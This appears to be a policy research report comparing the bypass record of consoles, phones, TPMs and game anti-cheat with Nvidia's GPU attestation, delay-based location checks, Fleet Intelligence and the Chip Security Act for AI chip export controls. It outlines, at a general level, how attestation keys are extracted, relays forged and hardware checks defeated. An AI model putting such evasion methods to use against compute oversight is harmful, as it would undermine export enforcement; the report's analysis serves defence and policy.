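Wrongful bans are hard to count because publishers keep most of the evidence secret. In October 2024, Activision said it had disabled a "workaround" that had led Ricochet to ban a small number of innocent players, and had restored their accounts. PC Gamer reported a cheat developer's claim, which Activision did not confirm, that people had used the workaround for months to get other players banned and could do so by typing two words into the game's chat.

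EA says Javelin's false positive rate is below 1%, and offers an appeals process. How reassuring this is depends on what the rate measures. If it is the share of bans that are wrong, at most ten in every 1,000 banned players are innocent. If it is the share of honest players who are wrongly accused, Javelin could accuse up to 571,000 innocent people among the 57.1 million players it protects.

Attestation can also wrongly flag honest players. Some versions of AMD's firmware TPM return an error during Activision's check, even when Windows shows that the TPM is on. The player needs new firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer, and in September 2025 some manufacturers had not released any. Activision says it reports such faults to manufacturers but cannot fix them itself. It puts players who fail the check in a separate group, which is milder than a ban but still keeps honest players out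 of most of the game. Techopedia's *Call of Duty’s Big Anti-Cheat Battle Is Becoming A Wider PC Security Issue* suggests making such checks optional and giving players who accept them better protection from cheats.

Linux players often have no way to comply. Fortnite, Call of Duty, Battlefield 6 and Valorant do not run on Valve's Steam Deck, a handheld PC that uses Linux. The difficulty is that owners can change the Linux kernel themselves, so publishers can't assume that the system beneath an anti-cheat driver is intact. Sims incorrectly attributes the problem to Linux not letting outside software into its kernel. A server could in principle use attestation to accept particular Linux kernels, but the publisher would have to maintain a list of them, as a bank would to accept GrapheneOS.

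Publishers have little commercial reason to support Linux. Collins and colleagues cite a 2023 figure that about 97% of players on Steam, the largest PC games shop, used Windows. EA's September 2026 update promised support for Windows PCs with Arm processors, but did not mention Linux.

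## How often these systems were bypassed

How often a security system was bypassed can be judged in five ways: whether anyone has published a bypass, how long it took, what share of devices it works on, what share of owners use it, and how long it lasts before an update or revocation stops it. The answers can be very different. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), a talk by members of fail0verflow, gives rough answers to all five for Nintendo's Wii, launched in 2006.

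| Question | Answer for the Wii |
|---|---|
| Had anyone published a bypass? | Yes |
| How long did it take? | One month |
| How many consoles were exposed? | 30 million of 73 million had a vulnerable bootloader (41%) |
| How many owners used a bypass? | One million used a popular program for running home-made software (1.4%) |
| How long did it last? | Hackers had broken even the latest of nine updates in three years |

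The figure for owners leaves out anyone who only played copied games, and the slides don't explain where the numbers came from.

The share of players who cheat also seems to be small. Collins and colleagues estimated that 30,000 to 174,000 people a month bought cheats from the 80 sites they studied. The upper figure is about 0.1% of the nearly 180 million monthly players of five games listed in their 2025 talk, although some people play several of these games and the estimate leaves out free cheats. A small share can still do a lot of damage, because one cheater can spoil a match for dozens of players and one console owner can copy a game for everyone else.

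The available Android figures are even less direct. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* cites Google data showing potentially harmful apps on 0.68% of devices that allowed apps from unknown sources and 0.08% of those that used only Google Play. Google counts both apps that owners install to take full control of their phones and apps that secretly click on adverts as potentially harmful. Many owners of modified phones have nothing to bypass, since *KeyDroid* found that apps request attestation for fewer than 1% of the keys they create.

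### What counts as broken, and from when

Whether the Nintendo Switch 2 was bypassed after one day, after 16 months or not at all depends on what counts as a bypass. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* describes how David Buchanan ran his own code on the console in June 2025. The code had no practical use, and Buchanan admitted he could not prove that his demonstration was not just a YouTube video. A later exploit was also confined to one app and, as Notebookcheck points out, could not run copied games or alter system software. The first public jailbreak of the wider system came 16 months after launch and did not reach the kernel.

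Estimates of how long a system stayed secure also depend on the starting date. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* says the PlayStation 3 stayed secure for four years. The fail0verflow talk put it at 12 months, counting from when Sony began selling a model that could not run Linux. Even the same person's figures can change. In the 2007 version of a list of hacked devices in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, the first iPhone lasted one month before it was hacked. In the 2010 version, it lasted 11 days.

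Ansari criticises AI governance papers for treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and proposes three tiers of attacker instead. Companies in the lowest tier want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules, and would mostly exploit flaws in firmware and licence checks. Similarly, a games console may stop people who can only download software but not someone with a soldering iron.

### The record in one table

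The table lists the earliest bypass with a known date and any later ones that reached a deeper part of the system. "Ban" means excluding a device from online services.

| System | Launch | First public bypass | What failed | Cost of each further device | Repair | What the verifier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate TPM chip | Before 2004 | 2004–2007 | Owners could reset the registers | Minutes of work, up to $5 of equipment | New motherboard design | Reject vulnerable models |
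| AMD firmware TPM (Zen 2 and 3) | 2019 | 2023 | Check on the firmware's signing key | 2–3 hours, $195 of reusable equipment | New chips only | Reject those processors |
| Android key attestation | 2016 | No reliable date | Factory keys shared by many phones | Almost nothing | New keys for some phones | Revoke keys or require newer phones |
| iPhone | 2007 | 2007 | iOS, and the Boot ROM on models up to the 11 | A cable and a computer for the Boot ROM flaws | iOS only | Stop approving old versions |
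| First Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Start-up code | A modchip | New chips only | Ban |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2006 | Disc drive, old kernel, then start-up check (2011) | Extra hardware for the 2011 attack | Kernel flaw only | Ban |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | System software, then Sony's signing key | Almost nothing | Partial | Ban |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | Years before the Xbox One's hardware | Browser and kernel | Almost nothing on old software | Most flaws | Require an update |
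| Xbox One | 2013 | 2024 (apps), 2026 (Boot ROM) | App system, then the 2013 model's Boot ROM | Perhaps $10 of parts and thousands of restarts | App system only | Exclude all 2013 models |
| Switch | 2017 | 2017 (one program), 2018 (Boot ROM) | Boot ROM | A piece of wire, or a modchip on later models | New hardware only | Ban |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 2021, shown but not released | Kernel | Almost nothing on old software | Yes | Require an update |
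| Xbox Series | 2020 | 2024 (apps) | App system | Little | Yes | Require an update |
| Switch 2 | 2025 | 2025 (one program), 2026 (wider system) | One program, then an app and the file system | Almost nothing on old software | Yes | Ban |
| Kernel anti-cheat | Varies | Before late 2023 | Flawed drivers, then memory access from separate hardware | $10–$240 a month | Repeated updates | Ban the account and PC |
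| Call of Duty's remote check | 2025 | 2026 | Microsoft's verifier | Unknown | Yes | Separate players who fail |

Only the Android, Call of Duty and two TPM rows involve remote attestation. The iPhone and consoles rely mainly on secure boot, so most of the evidence is about devices that check themselves. For kernel anti-cheat, the date of the first bypass means little because developers expect cheats to appear and try to keep them expensive and unreliable.

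### Systems that nobody has broken yet

If nobody has broken a console after six years, we know only that it lasts at least six years. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because the study ends before the event happens. In a 2019 talk, Chen said that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had gone nearly six years without a crack that enabled piracy or cheating, longer than any console before them. The Xbox One's Boot ROM then lasted another six and a half years. In 2007, a list in *Playstation 3 Hacking* marked the PlayStation 3 as "not yet" hacked, and the console lasted three more years.

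Leaving out unbroken systems makes security look worse than it is. Take the root of trust in the table's nine consoles. Five have been broken, after about four months (first Xbox), one year (Switch), four years (PlayStation 3), six years (Xbox 360) and 12 years (Xbox One). The average is 4.7 years. The other four have survived for 13 years (PlayStation 4), six years each (PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series) and a year and a half (Switch 2). If the chance of a break is the same every year for every console, the estimate should include this time as well:

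average time to a break = total years observed ÷ number of breaks

That gives an average of about ten years (50 ÷ 5). But with only five breaks, the data are consistent with any average from about four to 31 years. The chance of a break is also probably not constant, because newer consoles are better designed and interest in old ones fades.

Nintendo had sold 17.37 million Switch 2 consoles by the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026). The consoles share a design, so a single flaw could expose all of them. Months without a jailbreak therefore amounted to one successful test of that design rather than 17 million separate tests, and selling more consoles does not make the estimate of how often such systems are bypassed much more precise.

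### What the public record leaves out

The table omits bypasses that were kept secret, so the true dates may be earlier than those listed. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* says that several people had independently found the Switch's Boot ROM flaw before the group published its attack. The group had hesitated to publish for fear of helping pirates, but expected someone else to publish soon. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021) links to a report of a researcher who had a working kernel exploit for that console and no plan to release it. A buyer who intends to use an exploit has even more reason to keep it secret.

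Popular targets also attract more attackers. Nintendo's GameCube had fairly weak protection but went 12 months without being hacked, while the first Xbox, launched at about the same time, lasted four. *Playstation 3 Hacking* attributes this to hackers ignoring the GameCube until they had finished with the more powerful Xbox.

*Playstation 3 Hacking* argues that the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux on it, though no one can test this. Several readers replied that piracy was the real motive. One argued that Sony's decision in April 2010 to remove Linux from existing consoles could not have prompted the first commercial jailbreak, which must have taken many months to develop. But Sony had already left Linux off the new model in September 2009, which weakens that argument.

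The consoles are not independent tests either. Three companies made all nine, and Microsoft designed the Xbox One after seeing how people had broken its two predecessors. Companies also share suppliers, and fail0verflow thought its Switch attack could work on any device with the same Nvidia chip. Attackers also learn from earlier attacks, and they broke both the Xbox 360 and AMD's firmware TPM with faults that disrupted a comparison of hashes.

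### When a bypass pays

A simple cost model helps explain why some bypasses spread and others remain demonstrations. An attack pays when:

*N* × (*r* × *T* − *c*) > *F*

Here *N* is the number of devices, *r* is the value gained per device per day, *T* is the number of days until detection or revocation ends the benefit, *c* is the cost of applying the bypass to each device, and *F* is the cost of developing it. Rearranging gives the break-even number of devices:

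*N* = *F* ÷ (*r* × *T* − *c*)

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a bypass saves each console owner $1 a day on games and works for 300 days, so *r* × *T* is $300. Each console needs $100 of parts and labour, and the attack cost $500,000 to develop. Each console then returns $200, and the attack breaks even at 2,500 consoles. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Change | *r* × *T* | *c* | *F* | Break-even |
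|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $100 | $500,000 | 2,500 devices |
| Installation costs 80% less | $300 | $20 | $500,000 | 1,786 devices |
| The bypass lasts half as long | $150 | $100 | $500,000 | 10,000 devices |
| The bypass lasts a third as long | $100 | $100 | $500,000 | Never |
| Someone publishes the method | $300 | $100 | $0 | One device |

In this example, halving the life of the bypass quadruples the number of devices needed, because a shorter *T* reduces the gain but leaves *c* unchanged. Publishing the bypass helps attackers most, because with no development cost to recover, it is worthwhile even for a single owner.

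The model assumes the attacker knows in advance that the work will succeed. One commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* objects that spending a given sum doesn't guarantee a hack. An attacker who expects a one-in-five chance of success must gain five times as much from a working bypass to justify the same spending, which raises the break-even number from 2,500 to 12,500.

It also assumes that whoever pays *F* gets the benefits, which is often untrue. Hobbyists may spend years on a console out of curiosity and then publish the result for free. A company that tries to sell a bypass may lose customers to copies. According to ConsoleMods' *PS3:Scene History*, rivals had reverse-engineered the first commercial PlayStation 3 jailbreak device by 26 August 2010, and a free version appeared six days later.

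### Leaked keys, modchips and bans in the model

With a leaked Android batch key, *c* is close to zero, and *F* may also be small if the key leaks from a factory. The forger's main limit is *T*, because revoking the key stops everyone who uses it, and Google is likely to notice sooner if more phones use it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Google always revokes a key after 300,000 phone-days of misuse. A forger could then use it on 1,000 phones for 300 days or on 10,000 phones for 30 days. At $1 per phone per day, both are worth $300,000, so adding phones does not increase the total. But Google may hesitate to revoke a key that many honest owners share, which lengthens *T*.

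Modchips have a cost per console, though it tends to fall as people simplify the installation. For owners who stay offline, *T* may be the remaining life of the console. Makers respond mainly by selling corrected hardware, which limits *N* to older models. The Boot ROM attack on the Xbox One has a small *N* for this reason, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use. Finding the right timing for the attack was part of *F*, and Semiconductor Engineering says such searches take about 100,000 to several million restarts. Microsoft's $600 target for the same console was in effect a minimum for *c*.

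An online ban ends only the online part of *r*. In the illustration, buying a second console for $500 to get around the ban would raise *c* to $600, twice what the bypass is worth. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes attackers who want to avoid discovery from those who don't care. Detection alone does not end *T* for an offline owner who doesn't care about being discovered, so the maker also needs a way to disable the device.

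Game cheats fit the model less neatly because players pay *c* every month and the cheats often stop working. Collins and colleagues found that half of the cheats they tracked for The Finals went offline within a day of one update. Sellers also face lawsuits. Only one of the sites that the games company Bungie sued still sold a cheat for its game Destiny 2, but all of them sold cheats for other games. The lawsuits seem to have made Destiny 2 less attractive to cheat sellers without closing the market.

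### Which patterns hold across systems

Flaws in permanent code or silicon lasted for the life of the device on AMD processors, iPhones and several generations of consoles. At most, the verifier could reject every device of the affected model, including those with honest owners. Software flaws were much easier to fix, but owners of PCs, phones and consoles who wanted the bypass could refuse the update unless they needed an online service that required it.

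Attacks on several systems, including the first Xbox and the PlayStation 3, also became easier to repeat after they were published. The evidence that few owners use a bypass is weaker because it comes mainly from one estimate for the Wii and one for PC cheats, both of which are probably too low.

Better protection appears to make cheats more expensive and less reliable without ending cheating. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but the evidence it cites on cheat prices and uptime closely matches the Birmingham findings, so the two publications should probably count as one piece of evidence, covering 11 games.

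Other lessons each rest on a single case. Only the PlayStation 3's signing key was exposed because its maker reused secret numbers, and Call of Duty's check is the only public example of a games company's remote verifier accepting false measurements. Two consoles went more than a decade without a publicly known break of their hardware root of trust, but only the Xbox One has a published attack that shows how much work it took to break.

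## Attestation and location checks on AI chips today

Nvidia's recent AI chips (data-centre GPUs) can already attest to their identity and firmware. Nvidia uses this ability in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that it says covered more than 100,000 GPUs in November 2026. The company now says some cloud providers outside the United States must use the service. Congress is close to passing a law that could require location checks on exported chips. These developments are starting to provide evidence of how attestation works on AI chips themselves, though so far mainly with owners who chose to take part.

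### How an Nvidia GPU attests

Each GPU contains an attestation key, with a certificate that leads back to Nvidia's root key. The measurements cover the video BIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU) and the driver (the software through which the rest of the server uses it). The exchange follows the usual steps of remote attestation, as outlined in a developer's question on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The driver passes the verifier's nonce to a small processor inside the GPU, which signs the report. The verifier checks with an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for that version of the firmware and driver. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of each check.

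Suppose the report lists driver version 550.90.07. The verifier fetches the hashes Nvidia published for that version, and the attestation fails if any of them differs from the GPU's measurement. A customer can run these checks on its own computers or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Intel's attestation service also supports two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200.

The verifier also checks that a firmware hash in the certificate matches the one in the report. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar arrangement for the company's BlueField-3 network processor. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that Nvidia can change, and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The certificates therefore tie a key to particular firmware.

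According to Nvidia's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence, reference values are much easier to maintain for a GPU than for a PC because Nvidia generates them itself when it builds the firmware. The attestation report also identifies the individual GPU, so Nvidia can act against a single chip, whereas Google may have to shut out thousands of devices when it revokes an Android batch key.

### What the report leaves out

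A verifier enforcing an export rule would find only some of what it needs in the GPU's report.

| What the verifier wants to know | Whether the report includes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which model | Yes |
| Which individual chip it is | Yes |
| Which firmware and driver it has, and whether they match Nvidia's values | Yes |
| Whether secure boot is on and debugging is off | Yes |
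| Which AI model or other program it is running | No |
| How much computation it has done | No |
| Who owns or rents it | No |
| Where it is | No |

An optional field identifies the GPU's connections to the switches that link it with other GPUs. This may help a verifier work out how the chips in a server are connected, but it does not show what they are computing.

The system mainly protects a customer who rents a GPU and doesn't trust the company operating it. In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts the customer's data and isolates it from the operator's software. *Verification guide*, by the cloud company io.net, says a GPU's report proves that the GPU is genuine, has known-good firmware and is in confidential computing mode. The customer can withhold its data if the check fails.

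Under export controls, the chip's owner is the suspected violator and may not need anyone else's data. According to Nvidia's guide to its attestation software, a GPU in confidential mode does not become available for work automatically after the check. The user or the data centre's management software has to mark it as ready. Ordinary mode does not require this step. Neither mode gives a regulator control over the chip, because the owner can choose the mode and manage the server.

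### Evidence about the workload depends on the server

In confidential computing, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. That processor attests separately, and its measurements can cover the customer's software. Checking what a GPU is being used for therefore requires trusting the processor's attestation as well as the GPU's.

In October 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors and demonstrated forged attestations. They used a device costing about $1,000, attached to the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory. Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover this kind of physical attack. Unmitigated Risk, a security engineer's blog, includes the attack in a long record of confidential computing failures.

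Researchers reported several more failures in 2026:

- In January, they published a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that allowed the operator's software to interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine.
- Another group reconstructed people's prompts to a language model, word for word, from a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor. It observed patterns of memory access and did not break the encryption.
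- In March, a researcher extracted a root key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a processor for inexpensive PCs. The key is in permanent fuses, so an update cannot replace it.

For a regulator, a stolen attestation key is worse than exposed customer prompts. Exposed prompts harm the customer's privacy, but the server's attestation may still be accurate. Someone with the key can forge the server's report, and the regulator could not detect the forgery by checking a genuine report from the GPU.

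Unmitigated Risk attributes the record largely to reuse. Intel designed its early technology for a desktop PC with one user, and cloud companies then applied it to servers that many customers share. Reuse explains attacks by other customers or the operator's software better than it explains the attack on the memory bus. Intel's early design already treated the machine's owner as the attacker, so a hostile owner was not a new threat.

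Verifiers have also been slow to respond to known flaws. According to the blog's timeline, vulnerable Intel machines still counted as trusted in 2022, months after researchers disclosed the problem. The blog also cites a 2025 survey by the research company IDC in which 84% of organisations named checking attestations as their main difficulty with confidential computing.

### How delay limits distance

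The GPU's report contains no location, so a verifier has to infer it from something else. Satellite positioning is a poor choice. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and easy for an attacker to imitate.

Location verification by delay uses a server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a fresh challenge, starts a timer and stops it when the signed reply arrives. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so the chip can be no further away than:

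greatest distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km from Shenzhen in southern China. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't there.

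The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables do not run in straight lines, equipment along the route adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A verifier might subtract the usual signing time to get a tighter limit, but that limit could be wrong if the chip signs faster than usual. For example, if the verifier allows 5 milliseconds for signing, it will conclude that the chip is within 500 km, but a chip that signed in 1 millisecond could be 900 km away.

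Slow signing can make the result useless. A reply after half a second, the fastest time for Parno's TPMs, would allow a distance of up to 50,000 km, more than separates any two places on Earth. The strict limit also assumes the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, so an adversary with a direct radio link could be up to 1,500 km away and still reply in 10 milliseconds.

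A verifier can narrow down the area by using several landmarks, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It estimated that the firmware update would cost under $1 million. By comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months.

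The system might cost even less. A verifier may not need to build its own servers, since a demonstration with Nvidia H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud. The chips also already contain the key needed for the signed reply, according to Nvidia documentation cited by James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

### Stolen keys, slow networks and silent chips

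A timed challenge prevents the simplest relay attack. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward its messages. The landmark's challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen and the signature back, which takes at least 25 milliseconds however fast the smuggler's computer is.

But the measurement locates the key that signed the reply, and the verifier assumes that the key is still inside the GPU. If the smuggler extracts the key and puts it on the computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer can reply within 10 milliseconds while the GPU runs in Shenzhen. Unmitigated Risk's timeline, which runs to March 2026, lists no extraction of a key from an Nvidia GPU, but the H100's confidential mode has existed only since 2023.

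Congestion makes the result less precise. For the same honest GPU in Kuala Lumpur, the measurements might be:

| Network | Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance | Is Shenzhen ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 milliseconds | 400 km | Yes |
| Busy | 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Yes |
| Congested | 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | No |

Congestion can only make a chip appear farther away than it is, so the verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. If every reply is slow, the chip could be in China or behind a poor connection, so the delay doesn't prove smuggling.

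A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, but it could also be broken, switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. Suppose 1% of 100,000 monitored GPUs are out of service on a typical day. A smuggler who removes 50 would add little to the 1,000 already not replying. If 2,400 GPUs at one site stopped replying together, as might have happened in the case CNAS described, investigators would have a good reason to visit, though the chips might already be gone.

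### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia demonstrated a location feature privately in 2025. That December, TRT World reported an Nvidia official as saying that the software would be optional for customers and would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address, which usually identifies the country but not the building.

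The service became generally available in May 2026, at no charge. A program on each server collects information about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Most features help the owner, for example by showing which GPUs are overheating, about to fail or idle. The service also attests GPUs every day, or whenever the owner asks. Nvidia's technical introduction describes these functions in detail but does not mention the delay measurements.

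Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. According to Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, GPUs from the earlier Hopper generation can use the service without attestation. Hopper includes the H100, which vendors in Shenzhen have sold openly despite export controls. The H100 itself is capable of attestation, as Intel's service and the location demonstration show. Without a signed report, Nvidia must rely more on data from the owner's server, much as a game company relies on the player's PC when anti-cheat software checks it locally.

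In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the service if they wanted to become official partners. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that participation was still voluntary for others, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

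On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing. They must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still where they should be.

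TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia did not disclose any penalties for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the company also gave no starting date or method for checking location during an audit. If the method relies mainly on what customers enter when they register a server, it will be much weaker than a timed, signed reply.

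The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that the software works on a large scale, but not that it catches smugglers. Many of those GPUs belong to companies that enrolled because they wanted the monitoring features. A shell company that buys through a reseller has no such reason to enrol, and Nvidia may not know that the shell company is the final customer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell complete machines to data centres and cloud providers. He said he believed smugglers were obtaining such machines (*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, The Straits Times).

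Even a complete inventory may not settle whether a company has diverted chips, because the count can be out of date a week later. In the autumn, Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that US and Singaporean authorities were investigating, by saying Nvidia had counted every GPU in its deployments. At the December hearing, he said that recent reports had raised further questions and that he wanted to "get to the bottom of this", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

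A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without moving any of them. In November, the Commerce Department issued separate rules on such remote access. Enforcing those rules requires information about customers, which neither the GPU's signature nor its response time provides.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips have some way to show if they have been diverted to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that a chip had reached a prohibited user, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

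Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide how to verify a chip's location, and it would not necessarily have to measure delay. Infobae lists inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips as alternatives. English-language reports call the companies' statements "attestations", but they are ordinary promises with no cryptographic proof.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original. The chosen method must allow "reliable verification" as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. If Fleet Intelligence or a similar system can already locate chips, it will be harder to argue that location checks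 are not feasible.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. With enough warning, a company could move evidence before the inspectors arrived. As the CNAS example shows, even inspectors who come unannounced may find everything in order if they come too early. Frequent signed replies from the chips would leave a company less time to act between checks.

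By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the version that both chambers would vote on. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that negotiators had made few changes. In early December, Congress had not released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

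Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps both options, the Commerce Department could accept an inventory service without requiring timed replies. Infobae notes that the bill would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to propose operating licences in a separate bill next year.

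### Is the technology ready?

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, joined other industry bodies in asking Congress to study whether requirements were feasible before imposing them. In March 2026, it called the tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

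Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that monitoring exported chips is infeasible. The objection that the technology is untested is stronger. Nvidia has tested its software on many GPUs with cooperative owners, and researchers have demonstrated delay measurements on H100s, but neither test shows how well location checks would work against an owner trying to defeat them.

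In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that checking signals from chips would be the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae. This is plausible, because a landmark server can check many chips automatically, while inspectors have to travel to each data centre. But signal checks may not be enough on their own. Inspectors can look for chips that have stopped replying, and can use signed replies to decide which sites to visit.

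China's main internet regulator raised a different objection in 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door, meaning hidden access to a customer's systems. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. Transformer points out that locating a chip by measuring delay requires neither and does not expose the data the chip is processing.

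A foreign customer could still reasonably object to a system that reports its equipment to an American company for audits by the American government. Nvidia publishes the code of the program that runs on the server and says the program only reads information, without changing the server's settings. Customers can use the code to check what the program collects, but not to check the GPU's own firmware, so they still have to trust Nvidia to some extent.

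Opponents of the bill argue that customers who lack this trust may turn to suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips the United States cannot monitor. How many switch depends on how good the alternatives are. Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and production, so customers who object to monitoring may accept it for now, but might not if Chinese chips catch up.

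## What carries over to AI chips and what does not

Few hostile owners are known to have tested the attestation and location checks on AI chips, so consumer devices still provide the best evidence of what such owners can do. But AI chips differ from consoles and phones in ways that can help either the defender or the attacker.

### Nine points of comparison

| Point | Are AI chips easier or harder to protect? | Consumer case |
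|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill and funds | Harder | One researcher led the attack on the Xbox One |
| Value of a bypass on one device | Harder | Microsoft wanted a bypass to cost more than about $600 of games |
| Physical possession | As hard as a console | Owners used fault injection on the Xbox 360 |
| Dependence on the maker's network and updates | Harder now, easier if chips need licences | Offline console owners refuse updates |
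| Number of devices an attacker needs | Easier, unless the bypass is a class break | The Xbox 360 attack needed work on every console, but Sony's leaked key did not |
| Chance of inspection | Easier where inspectors can go | Console makers cannot visit players' homes |
| Harm to honest users from revocation | Easier for one chip, harder for a whole model | Nintendo can ban one Switch, but revoking an Android batch key affects many phones |
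| Maker's own incentive | Harder | Piracy costs console makers game sales |
| Cost of one undetected failure | Easier for one chip, harder for a class break | One hacked Switch 2 can supply a game to many people |

The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is meant to withstand a covert project with $1 billion to spend and, more ambitiously, a state that attacks openly. Attackers with less money can also afford better tools than before. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that prices are falling for scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams. Someone used a scanning electron microscope to read the Xbox One's Boot ROM. Focused ion beams can alter the wiring inside a finished chip, but the circuits on the latest AI chips are too small for most of these tools to edit.

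A smuggler's data centre can run without connecting to the chipmaker's servers, much as a console can be played offline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips stop working unless their owners regularly install new firmware, for example every three months. Owners could then no longer protect a bypass by refusing updates, unless the bypass also disabled the update check. Microsoft dropped its plan for a daily online check on the Xbox One because customers objected. Data-centre operators might object less, since licensing a chip need not involve an internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that owners of chips kept offline could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

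A games pirate needs only one console, but DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train its V3 model, and Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3. One unlocked AI chip is therefore of little use to a developer of large models. A secret class break, which would work on every chip of the same design, would be much worse, because a regulator might go on trusting thousands of false reports. Console makers can see pirated games circulating, but a regulator may get no such warning, because a developer can keep a training run private.

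If a whole model of chip has a flaw, a regulator could refuse to license any of the affected chips, but this would stop work at every honest data centre that uses them. The regulator would probably hesitate, as Google does to revoke widely shared phone keys.

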